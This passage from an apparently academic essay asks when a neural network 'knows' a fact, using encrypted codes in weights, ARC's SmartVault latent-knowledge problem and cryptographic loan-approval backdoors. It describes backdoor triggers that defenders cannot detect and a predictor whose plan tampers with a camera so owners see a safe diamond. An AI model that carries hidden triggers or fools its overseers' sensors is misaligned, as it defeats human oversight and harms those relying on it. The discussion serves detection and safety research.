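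|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Always right | x XOR p | 1 bit | 0 |
| B | Always right | x | 1 bit | 1/2 |

The usable information is the V-information of Xu and colleagues, for any family of predictors that contains both a 50/50 guess and the correct reading of the register. In both systems, the penalty is 1 bit without the register and 0 with it. But B predicts wrongly whenever the wiring is reversed, which is half the time.

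Wu shows why we can't simply build the network into the measure by letting V contain only what B itself computes. If B's family contained only constant predictions, the register would hold no usable information for B, but that is an extra assumption, which doesn't follow from B's having used a bad rule. If the family instead contained a single predictor that always puts all its probability on one answer, one mistake would make its average penalty infinite and the subtraction meaningless.

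An unused fact also differs from a lost one. Wu proves that if two histories leave a system in the same state but require different answers, no procedure that uses only that state can be right in both cases, and guessing fails at least half the time on average. The network that stores 0813 after the owner has burned the one-time pad has lost the code, because 2750 and 1234 could both have produced that number. The fact in B's register is only unused, because rewriting one line of B would make it predict correctly.

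### Testing for use by intervening

To test whether a network uses a fact, researchers can change the activations that seem to store it and see whether the output changes to match. Suppose a network decrypts the safe's note, and a probe finds 2750 in the activations of layer 20. The researcher asks for the code, overwrites the pattern for 2750 at that layer with the pattern for 1234, and lets the remaining layers run. If the network prints 1234, the later layers read the code from that place. If it still prints 2750, they got it from somewhere else, perhaps another copy. The researcher should also make equally large random changes for comparison, since damaging any part of a network can alter its output.

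The same test would distinguish A from B. Flipping the register changes A's predictions and leaves B's unchanged.

A less demanding test is whether a classifier makes the same mistakes as the person whose brain activity it reads. de-Wit and colleagues discuss a study in which people sorted shapes into three categories. A classifier could identify the category from activity in several brain areas, but its mistakes matched people's mistakes in only one of them. They consider this useful but incomplete, since two things can go wrong together without one causing the other. They prefer an experiment in which van Kerkoerle and colleagues recorded from two visual areas at once. Inducing fast rhythms in the earlier area increased activity in the later one, and inducing slow rhythms in the later area increased activity in the earlier one. This identifies both a receiver and the aspect of the signal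 it responds to.

Researchers can intervene much more precisely on artificial networks. The simplest intervention, ablation, disables one component. In a 2026 preprint that Wu discusses, Agarwal, Dalal and Misra tested small transformers on tasks whose exact probabilities can be calculated, and the models' predictions came very close to them. Various mechanisms could have produced such predictions, but ablations and an analysis of attention, which lets a transformer draw on earlier parts of its input, supported one in which the network looks up stored items by their content. The result shows how researchers can test whether a network uses information it contains, but because the tasks were artificial, it is only weak evidence about how large language models store facts.

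Inserting a fact is weaker evidence than changing one that is already there. In another of Wu's constructions, two systems both work out θ, but only one copies it to the memory it uses for predictions. If an experimenter writes θ into that memory, both systems predict perfectly. The experiment shows that the system that doesn't copy θ could use it if it were in that memory, but the system never puts it there on its own.

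### The safe's code

Under this proposal, if the key is nowhere in the system, the network knows the ciphertext but not the code, because it can print the stored string but can't use the code in any computation. This remains true when the engineer arrives with the key, and it would remain true if someone broke the cipher. The same holds when the weights contain an RSA ciphertext and the public key, as long as the network can't factor the modulus itself. If the modulus is only 8051, a capable language model may well be able to factor it, and then it could recover the code.

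When the key and the ciphertext are both in the weights, the network knows the code if it also has a working decryption routine. Without one, it doesn't, even though an inspector could copy out both strings and decrypt the ciphertext on another machine. If the key arrives with the input, the network knows the code while it is processing that input but not before. Halpern and colleagues allow for this change by letting an agent's algorithm depend on the information it receives.

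Homomorphic encryption is a harder case for this proposal. If someone replaced the stored encryption of 2750 with an encryption of 6000, the network's comparison with 5000 would give the engineer the opposite answer. The code therefore affects the later computation, so the network seems to use it. But only someone with the key can see that difference. Nobody else can distinguish the replacement from a new encryption of 2750 with fresh random numbers. Detecting the difference therefore depends on the experimenter's resources, which the proposal was meant to leave out.

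We also can't count every output that means something to the key holder as use, because a network that merely prints the ciphertext produces such an output too, and we have just said that it doesn't know the code. One could require that the network do some work on the code, as the comparison does, but I think the algorithmic definition handles the case better. If the network must answer whether the code is above 5000, it has only an encrypted bit, not a "Yes" or a "No", and it can't open the safe or do anything else differently because of that bit. Halpern and colleagues introduced explicit knowledge because agents can act only on what they explicitly know, and by that standard the network doesn't know the code.

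### Recognising a trigger without being able to make one

In the signature version of Snoogle's backdoor, the loan decision flips when the signature check succeeds. The later computation uses the result of the check, so the network knows that an application that passes is a trigger.

It doesn't follow that the network knows a trigger, because it can check signatures but, like anyone else without Snoogle's private key, can't feasibly make one. In the terms of Halpern and colleagues, its algorithm answers "Yes" or "No" to every statement of the form "this application is a trigger", but answers "?" when asked to produce a trigger itself. "The network knows the trigger" could mean that it can recognize a trigger or that it can produce one, and the proposal works only after we choose between these meanings.

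The network's knowledge may also be narrow, since the result of the check is used in the loan decision and perhaps nowhere else. If the same network could answer questions in words, it might deny having seen a trigger. Steiner's sealed-off visual information similarly affects behaviour without being available for other purposes.

In the random-features version, by contrast, adding the key to an application flips the decision without any component checking for a trigger. The output layer receives the kind of numbers it would receive for some other ordinary application and treats them the same way. So the network doesn't know that the application is a trigger, although a customer who has the original application can tell that it is.

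If a network has an obfuscated backdoor, the proposal can lead to a verdict that a defender cannot check. The program of Christiano and colleagues contains an instruction to output the wrong bit on x*, so in some sense it recognises x*. Interventions wouldn't reveal this to a defender, because every feasible intervention is an efficient computation on the program's description, and the proof covers all such computations. The program's builder could say that it recognises x*, but a defender with the same program and x* would have no evidence either way.

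### Which inputs count, and which part is the reader

System B ignores its register when it predicts the lamp but reads it when someone asks about the wiring, so whether B uses θ depends on which inputs we consider. Language models also use a fact on some inputs and not others. Wu cites experiments by Berglund and colleagues, who trained models on facts linking a name to a description. The models often failed when asked in the opposite direction, although they did better when the fact was in the prompt. Testing a model in only one direction therefore can't show that the information is missing or that it is available in general.

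A defender of the proposal can reply that a claim about what a network knows should specify the inputs it covers. Halpern and colleagues similarly call an algorithm complete with respect to a set of statements and a set of local data, meaning it gives definite answers for those cases. B then knows θ for questions about the wiring but not for predictions about the lamp, without contradiction.

But we have to exclude inputs that supply the fact or the key. If a prompt contains the key and instructions for decryption, a capable network can decode the string it had only memorised. If a prompt gives the code 2750, even an untrained network with a copying mechanism could print it. The cost-based definition handled this through the elicitor's prior information and the requirement that the elicitor could not succeed without the network.

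The other objection is about where to draw the line between the reader and what it reads. Suppose the ciphertext is in layer 5 of a network and the decryption key is in the weights of layer 25. The network as a whole can decrypt the ciphertext, but layers 6 to 24 can't. Halpern and colleagues acknowledge this difficulty in their framework, where a cryptographic key can count either as data or as part of the decryption algorithm. They write that there is, in general, "more than one way to 'cut the cake'", and that the right choice depends on the application.

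Sometimes the wiring shows which parts of a system could receive a signal. For activity in the primary visual cortex, de-Wit and colleagues consider the next visual areas plausible receivers and the motor cortex an unlikely one, because it has no direct input from the primary visual cortex. In a neural network, one can likewise trace which components take input from a given set of activations. If the question is what the network does, the natural observer is everything between those activations and the output.

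How the parts are connected doesn't settle where the network ends, though. Suppose a developer moves the decryption key from the weights to a server, and the network queries that server whenever someone asks for the code. Its answers stay the same. The network still knows the code if we count the server as part of it, but not if we count only the weights.

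## Whether dependence on the elicitor is a flaw

Suppose someone steals the decryption key from that server on a Monday night and posts it online. The network's weights don't change. The inspector, who has had a copy of them all along, couldn't decrypt the stored ciphertext on Monday but can read the safe's code in a fraction of a second on Tuesday. By the cost-based definition, the network knows the code relative to the inspector on Tuesday but didn't on Monday. This looks like a mistake in the definition, and three other objections also assume that the definition shouldn't depend on the elicitor.

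### A leaked key changes what the network knows

1. What a network knows depends only on what the network is like.
2. Leaking a key changes nothing in the network.
3. By the cost-based definition, leaking a key can change what the network knows.
4. So the definition doesn't capture what a network knows.

The best reply rejects step 1. Many ordinary properties depend on two things and can change when either of them does. Egyptian hieroglyphs became legible in the 1820s, when Jean-François Champollion worked out how to read them, although the inscriptions themselves had not changed. Table salt dissolves in water but hardly at all in cooking oil. Chemists deal with this by naming the solvent, and they don't conclude that solubility is a defective concept.

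"Anyone who has this key can get the code from this network" was true on Monday, before the key leaked, and was still true on Tuesday, just as salt is soluble in water even while it sits in a dry mine. If we listed every kind of elicitor by budget, access and prior information, and recorded whether each could get the code, the leak would change none of the entries. It only moved the inspector from the entry for people without the key to the entry for people with it.

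Elga and Rayo's *Fragmentation and information access* (2019) argues that we need a list of this kind to describe human minds. Their first example is a phone book sorted by number. It has the same entries as one sorted by name, but hackers in the early 1980s prized it because it let them find the name behind a number at once. Memory can work like this too. Jack can't say who lives in apartment 23-H, but when asked how he knows Beatrice Ogden, he immediately answers that she lives in 23-H. Elga and Rayo use the term "elicitation condition" for a situation in which an agent has to use its information. They describe a mind by an access table, which gives the information available under each condition.

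The comparison with keys holds only when the network itself does the decrypting. Jack's table predicts what Jack will say. If the engineer types the key into the prompt, a table for the network can likewise have a row for prompts that contain the key, and it predicts that the network will print 2750. But if the engineer copies out the ciphertext and decrypts it on a laptop, the network does nothing differently, and saying that it knows the code is about as odd as saying that a stone knows its inscription. The objection is right that "the engineer can read the code from the network" describes this case better than "the network knows the code", and the cost-based definition works just as well with that wording.

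### A weak elicitor can declare the network ignorant

1. A network knows a fact relative to an elicitor only if that elicitor can get the fact out of it.
2. The SmartVault's owners can't get the predictor to reveal that the diamond is gone.
3. So, relative to the owners, the predictor doesn't know that the diamond is gone.
4. Latent knowledge is a safety problem only if the network has it.
5. So the owners have no safety problem, and worse tools would make them safer still.

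The conclusion is absurd. The mistake is in step 4, which mentions having knowledge without saying relative to whom. The owners' problem is a difference between two verdicts, which an access table for the predictor makes visible:

| Elicitation condition | Information available |
|---|---|
| The predictor has to forecast the footage that a plan will produce | The plan interferes with the camera |
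| The owners ask whether the diamond is still there | Only what the footage shows |

A definition without elicitors has trouble describing this. Elga and Rayo argue that if we say Jack believes Beatrice Ogden lives in 23-H, we predict that he can answer both questions, and if we say he doesn't, we predict that he can answer neither. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz makes a similar point about missing an easy checkmate. He doesn't think it helps to say that he had believed in an impossible position where his move was safe, because his problem was "one of access, not ignorance". He finds models that divide a person's information into fragments more promising, although he calls them a crude simplification.

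A network's knowledge of a fact depends on the elicitor, but the fact itself does not. One comment on ARC's announcement of the SmartVault report points out that we can imagine simple universes in which the diamond has unambiguously stayed in the room, although nothing a person could do would reveal it.

A practical version of the objection remains. A developer could test a model with poor tools, find nothing and announce that the model doesn't know how to do something dangerous. That result applies only to elicitors with the same resources or fewer. If a weak elicitor can extract a fact, a stronger one can too, although the stronger one may not need the network to do so. A claim that a network doesn't know something should therefore state the elicitor's budget, access and prior information, and for safety purposes these need to be generous.

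### A strong elicitor can supply the knowledge itself

1. A network knows whatever an elicitor can get out of it.
2. A strong enough elicitor can work out the answer to any computable question and then choose a way of reading the network's activations that yields this answer.
3. So, relative to a strong enough elicitor, every network knows everything computable.

The clause "could not do so without N" blocks this argument, because the elicitor in step 2 doesn't need the network. But the clause also implies that, relative to a strong enough elicitor, no network knows anything computable.

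Philosophers have had a similar argument about waterfalls. A waterfall turns each possible initial state into a final state, and with suitable labels for the states we can interpret this as a program for playing chess. John Searle and others concluded that a computation has meaning only relative to an observer. *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* responds by considering how someone would use a waterfall to choose chess moves. They would need one fast procedure to translate a chess position into an initial state, and another to translate the final state back into a good move. Aaronson thinks it overwhelmingly likely that these procedures would do all the chess computation themselves. He conjectures that for any chess program that consults a waterfall, there is an equally good program that doesn't and that needs similar time and memory.

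Complexity theorists faced the same difficulty when they defined the hardest problems in P, the class of problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time. A problem in P should count as hardest if every other problem in P can be translated into it, so that a solver for it could be used to solve the others. But if the translator may itself run in polynomial time, every problem in P qualifies, because the translator can solve the original problem without using the solver. One standard remedy is to limit the translator's working memory to an amount that grows only with the logarithm of the input's length. Aaronson draws the general lesson that the translator has to be weaker than the problem.

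For neural networks, this means that a decoder should be too weak to produce the fact by itself. If a linear probe can detect tampering from the predictor's activations but not from the raw footage, the predictor did most of the computation. If the decoder is a network as large as the predictor, its success is much weaker evidence, because it may have worked out the tampering for itself. But a decoder that is too weak will miss facts and bring back the previous objection. We can avoid choosing a single level of strength by measuring how much computation the network saves the elicitor. This is the computation the elicitor needs without the network minus the computation it needs with it, including what it takes to find the decoder. Aaronson roughly estimates that perfect play on an ordinary chessboard would take about 10<sup>60</sup> steps. Someone who used a waterfall would still need about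 that many, so the waterfall saves nothing.

#### Knowledge that arrives with the elicitor's information

An elicitor can also supply the fact itself with little computation. Suppose a network that has nothing to do with the safe has memorised a phone number ending in 4410. Someone who knows that the safe's code is 2750 gives a friend the string 2760. The friend reads 4410 from the network, subtracts 2760 digit by digit without borrowing, and obtains the code. The friend couldn't have got the code from 2760 alone, and the subtraction takes almost no computation. So neither the clause "could not do so without N" nor a penalty for computation rules this case out.

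The requirement that the elicitor succeed reliably over a range of cases rules this out. If the owner had chosen the code 1234, the network would still contain 4410, and the friend would still get 2750. With the one-time pad, the owner would have stored 9397 instead of 0813, and the engineer would have recovered 1234 with the same pad, 8163. The elicitor's prior information must therefore stay fixed while the fact varies. This also removes the odd result that the engineer's copy of the pad counts as knowing the code relative to the inspector, because the pad would have been the same whatever code the owner chose.

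Something similar can happen by accident when a reporter learns from human answers. Gödel's completeness theorem implies that any consistent set of sentences in standard logic is true under some interpretation, and logicians can build such an interpretation from arbitrary symbols. A reporter that only has to agree with people could use the predictor's activations as those symbols and attach the word "diamond" to whatever makes the owners' answers true.

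Suppose the owners have labelled 20 nights with "still there" or "gone", and the predictor has a million activations that are each on or off at random. Each activation has a one in 2<sup>20</sup> chance of matching all 20 labels, so we should expect about one accidental match. With 40 labels, the expected number falls to about one in a million, so more examples get rid of accidental matches.

Human labels don't rule out a reporter that works out what a person would say and then builds an interpretation that makes this answer true, because it agrees with every label. It is the human simulator with an extra step. We can identify it by asking, as Aaronson does about the waterfall, whether it would do just as well without the activations. It would, given only the footage. But its answers on the labelled nights look perfect, so we have to understand how the reporter works to apply this test.

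### Two elicitors can disagree and both be right

1. The engineer says that the network knows the code, and the inspector says that it doesn't.
2. By the cost-based definition, both are right.
3. Two people who contradict each other can't both be right.
4. So the definition is inconsistent.

The engineer and the inspector don't contradict each other, any more than someone in Lisbon who says it is noon contradicts someone in Tokyo who says it is evening. The engineer and the inspector each left out who is trying to read the note. Once they add that, they can agree that the engineer can read it and the inspector can't. But if two inspectors have the same weights, computers and information, and only one of them says the code can't feasibly be recovered, they do disagree, and one of them is wrong.

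Elga and Rayo give another example of why we can't merge the verdicts. A witness confidently picks thin, bearded men out of police line-ups, but when she works with a sketch artist, she confidently describes a fat man without a beard. If we say she believes the culprit had a beard, we wrongly predict the sketch. If we say she is unsure, we can't explain her confidence. If we say she believes both, we can't distinguish her from a second witness who picks beardless men and describes bearded ones to the artist. An access table describes both witnesses correctly. Elga and Rayo (2021), in *Fragmentation and logical omniscience*, develop this into a theory of decisions, in which one state of mind consists of several sets of degrees of belief, each for a different choice situation.

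A simple rule that would give a single answer is that the network knows a fact if any elicitor can get it out. The philosopher David Lewis tentatively accepted a similar rule for people, on which someone knows whatever any compartment of their mind knows. Elga and Rayo find the corresponding rule for belief tempting but reject it. They would say that a person with a divided mind believes something only if the access table predicts enough of the behaviour people associate with that belief. By that standard, a network whose only connection to the safe's code is a ciphertext that the engineer can decrypt on a laptop is far from knowing the code.

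A more serious worry is that there may be too many elicitors. If every key, wording and time of day counts as a separate one, a list of verdicts only records which ones succeeded and explains nothing. Elga and Rayo face the same problem with elicitation conditions. They want conditions fine enough to capture as much of the agent's rational behaviour as possible, but coarse enough to give a reasonably systematic description.

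Aaronson's approach to knowledge has a related difficulty. He suggests that knowing the answer to a question often means having a fast method for answering a whole family of questions, but a question can belong to several families. People find it hard to tell whether a large number is composite, but easy if it ends in 0. So whether someone knows that 432,150 is composite depends on whether they notice its last digit. Settling on a few standard cases helps with both problems.

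### The budget that trained the network

Four observers are natural candidates for a standard:

- **Any efficient observer** has the weights and may run any polynomial-time program, but must write the program before the designer draws any secrets.
- **The network itself** counts as knowing what its own later computation can use.
- **An elicitor with the training budget** has the weights, whatever training data the designer hands over, and as much computing power as the training took.
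- **An elicitor with the designer's secrets** has the weights and the keys, but not the plain text of any hidden note.

The training budget comes from the SmartVault report. Christiano and colleagues let an elicitation method change the network's architecture and training, as long as the new training takes about the same resources. The changed network must also run about as fast and, when nobody asks it a question, do its original task about as well.

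One of their reasons for hoping that this is enough was that the reporter can reuse the predictor's work. Suppose the predictor represents what is at each point in space, while the owners think in terms of "inside the SmartVault", "in a robber's pack" or "out of the country". An honest reporter can go through the points until it finds the diamond and then pick the matching phrase. A room of 10 by 10 by 3 metres has 300 million points at a spacing of one centimetre, so a single pass takes very little computation compared with training.

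The questions are also about simple facts. In a comment on ARC's announcement, Ajeya Cotra imagines a robber who steals the diamond with some complicated new technology. Explaining the method so that people understand it might exceed the training budget, but they can understand that the diamond is no longer in the room.

Christiano and colleagues had also found that penalising slow reporters gives honest translation a meaningful advantage over imitating people, but not enough to solve the problem. They thought nobody had yet produced a counterexample that cleanly captured a fundamental difficulty. Christiano put the chance that the problem can be solved even in the worst case at perhaps 50 percent.

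In their later paper on backdoors, Christiano and colleagues add that developers who worry about their own model have its whole training history. They think ordinary training is unlikely to produce the kind of obfuscated program used in their proof. They find it much more plausible that a trained model would be obfuscated in a looser sense, and suggest that the training history, including the data, may then contain enough information to find the trigger.

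These reasons are mostly about compute at run time. Going through 300 million points takes little compute once we know which activations stand for which points, but finding that out requires a search, and none of the arguments puts a firm limit on how long the search takes. Matolcsi later reported odds from ARC that also suggest less confidence, although they were for a plan broader than the original problem.

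If someone has encrypted a fact on purpose, we can compare the training compute with the compute needed to break the cipher. Suppose training used 100,000 GPUs for three months, or 25,000 GPU-years. Scaling up from RSA-896 as before, we estimate that breaking a 1,024-bit key would take roughly 900 GPU-years, while breaking a 2,048-bit key would take 40 million times the training compute. So if the weights contain the safe's code encrypted with a 1,024-bit key, the network knows the code relative to an elicitor with as much compute as training used.

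A small network that took 100 GPU-years to train could contain the same encrypted code, but it would not know the code by this standard. Under this standard, whether a network knows a fact therefore depends on how much compute its developer used to teach it everything else.

### The verdicts compared

The table gives each observer's verdict on the safe's code in the five encryption cases, and on the triggers in the two versions of Snoogle's backdoor. The outside observers can run the network but haven't seen anyone else's prompts. The training budget is 25,000 GPU-years.

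| Case | Any efficient observer | The network itself | Elicitor with the training budget | Elicitor with the designer's secrets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ciphertext in the weights, key nowhere in the system | No | No | No | Yes |
| Ciphertext, key and decryption routine in the weights | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Key arrives with the input | No | Only while the key is in the prompt | No | Yes |
| Weights determine the RSA key | No | No, unless it can factor the modulus | At 1,024 bits yes, at 2,048 bits no | Yes |
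| Network computes on encrypted data | No | No | No | Yes |
| Signature backdoor | Can find the check but can't make a trigger | Can recognise a trigger but can't make one | Can find the check but can't make a trigger | Yes |
| Random-features backdoor | No | No | No | Yes |

All four give the same answer only when the ciphertext, the key and the decryption routine are in the weights. The training budget and the efficient observer give nearly the same answer here because a designer can always make a key longer with little effort. The choice between them matters more for facts that nobody encrypted and for rules that an attacker planted through labelled examples. Kaneko proved that an elicitor with as many examples as the attacker can learn such a rule by repeating the attacker's training.

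### What each observer is good for

Cryptographers use the efficient observer because they can prove things about it. A "no" in its column means that no feasible inspection of the weights will succeed, as long as the assumptions hold. The bank can then stop looking for a random-features backdoor and work on generating the random numbers jointly with Snoogle.

The observer has to write its program before the designer draws the secrets, so there is only one verdict, and a later leak doesn't change it. The weak-elicitor objection survives, because the random-features backdoor can still be used to cheat the bank when the verdict is "no". The strong-elicitor objection also survives, because an observer with any polynomial amount of computing can do for itself whatever a known fast method does, so the network gets no credit for that work.

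Polynomial time is an asymptotic standard, so it suits families of networks with longer and longer keys, but judging one network requires a specific number of steps. Aaronson points out that even perfect chess on an ordinary board can be computed in a constant number of steps, and polynomial time allows any constant.

When the aim is to describe what a network does, the network itself is the best observer. The answer then doesn't depend on leaks or on the quality of an outsider's tools, and it doesn't include anything an outsider computes. The disagreement objection still applies in another form, because people can disagree about where the network ends and which inputs count.

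The verdict can also depend on when the question is asked, as another exchange under ARC's announcement shows. Suppose the SmartVault's AI connects the camera to a box that simulates what people would expect to see if the diamond were safe. From then on, the predictor can forecast the footage by simulating the box, without representing the empty pedestal. One commenter concluded that the model then has no latent knowledge of the difference between the diamond being safe and only appearing safe. The reply was that the model knew about the corruption in the sense that it had caused it, and had reasoned about the tampering to predict its effect. To protect the diamond, the owners would have to ask before the box is in place.

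Developers who need assurance about a model they trained themselves can't use the network as their only observer, because they don't already have a way of asking it that they trust. An elicitor limited to the training budget suits them better. They have already spent that much once, so they can't blame a negative finding on a lack of resources, and this answers most of the weak-elicitor objection. A negative finding still doesn't rule out anything that someone planted with strong cryptography, so a "no" from this elicitor gives them little assurance about a model from a supplier they don't trust.

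The strong-elicitor objection is harder to answer for this budget. With the original data, an elicitor could spend the entire budget on training a copy of the network, leaving nothing for getting the fact out, so the original network still makes a difference, but only just. An elicitor with twice the budget could train the copy and question it too. By the clause "could not do so without N", the original would then know nothing that came from its training data. Measuring how much work the network saves gives a more sensible answer, since the original still saves this elicitor all the work of training.

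To forecast misuse, we need to consider everyone who might hold the secrets. The bank's losses depend on what Snoogle and its customers can do with the signing key, and an auditor's failure to make a trigger doesn't change them. If a developer encrypts dangerous instructions in a model's weights, the forecast has to include everyone who has the key, everyone who might steal it, and anyone who might be able to break the cipher while copies of the weights still exist. The change described in the leaked-key objection is one the forecaster wants to know about, because a leak does change who can misuse the model.

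The strong-elicitor objection applies most strongly to this observer. Designers often know the hidden fact as well as the key, so they don't need the network to learn the fact. That is why the elicitor in the table has the key but not the note. If ordinary training made the fact hard to decode, there is no key, and this elicitor can do no more than one with the training budget.
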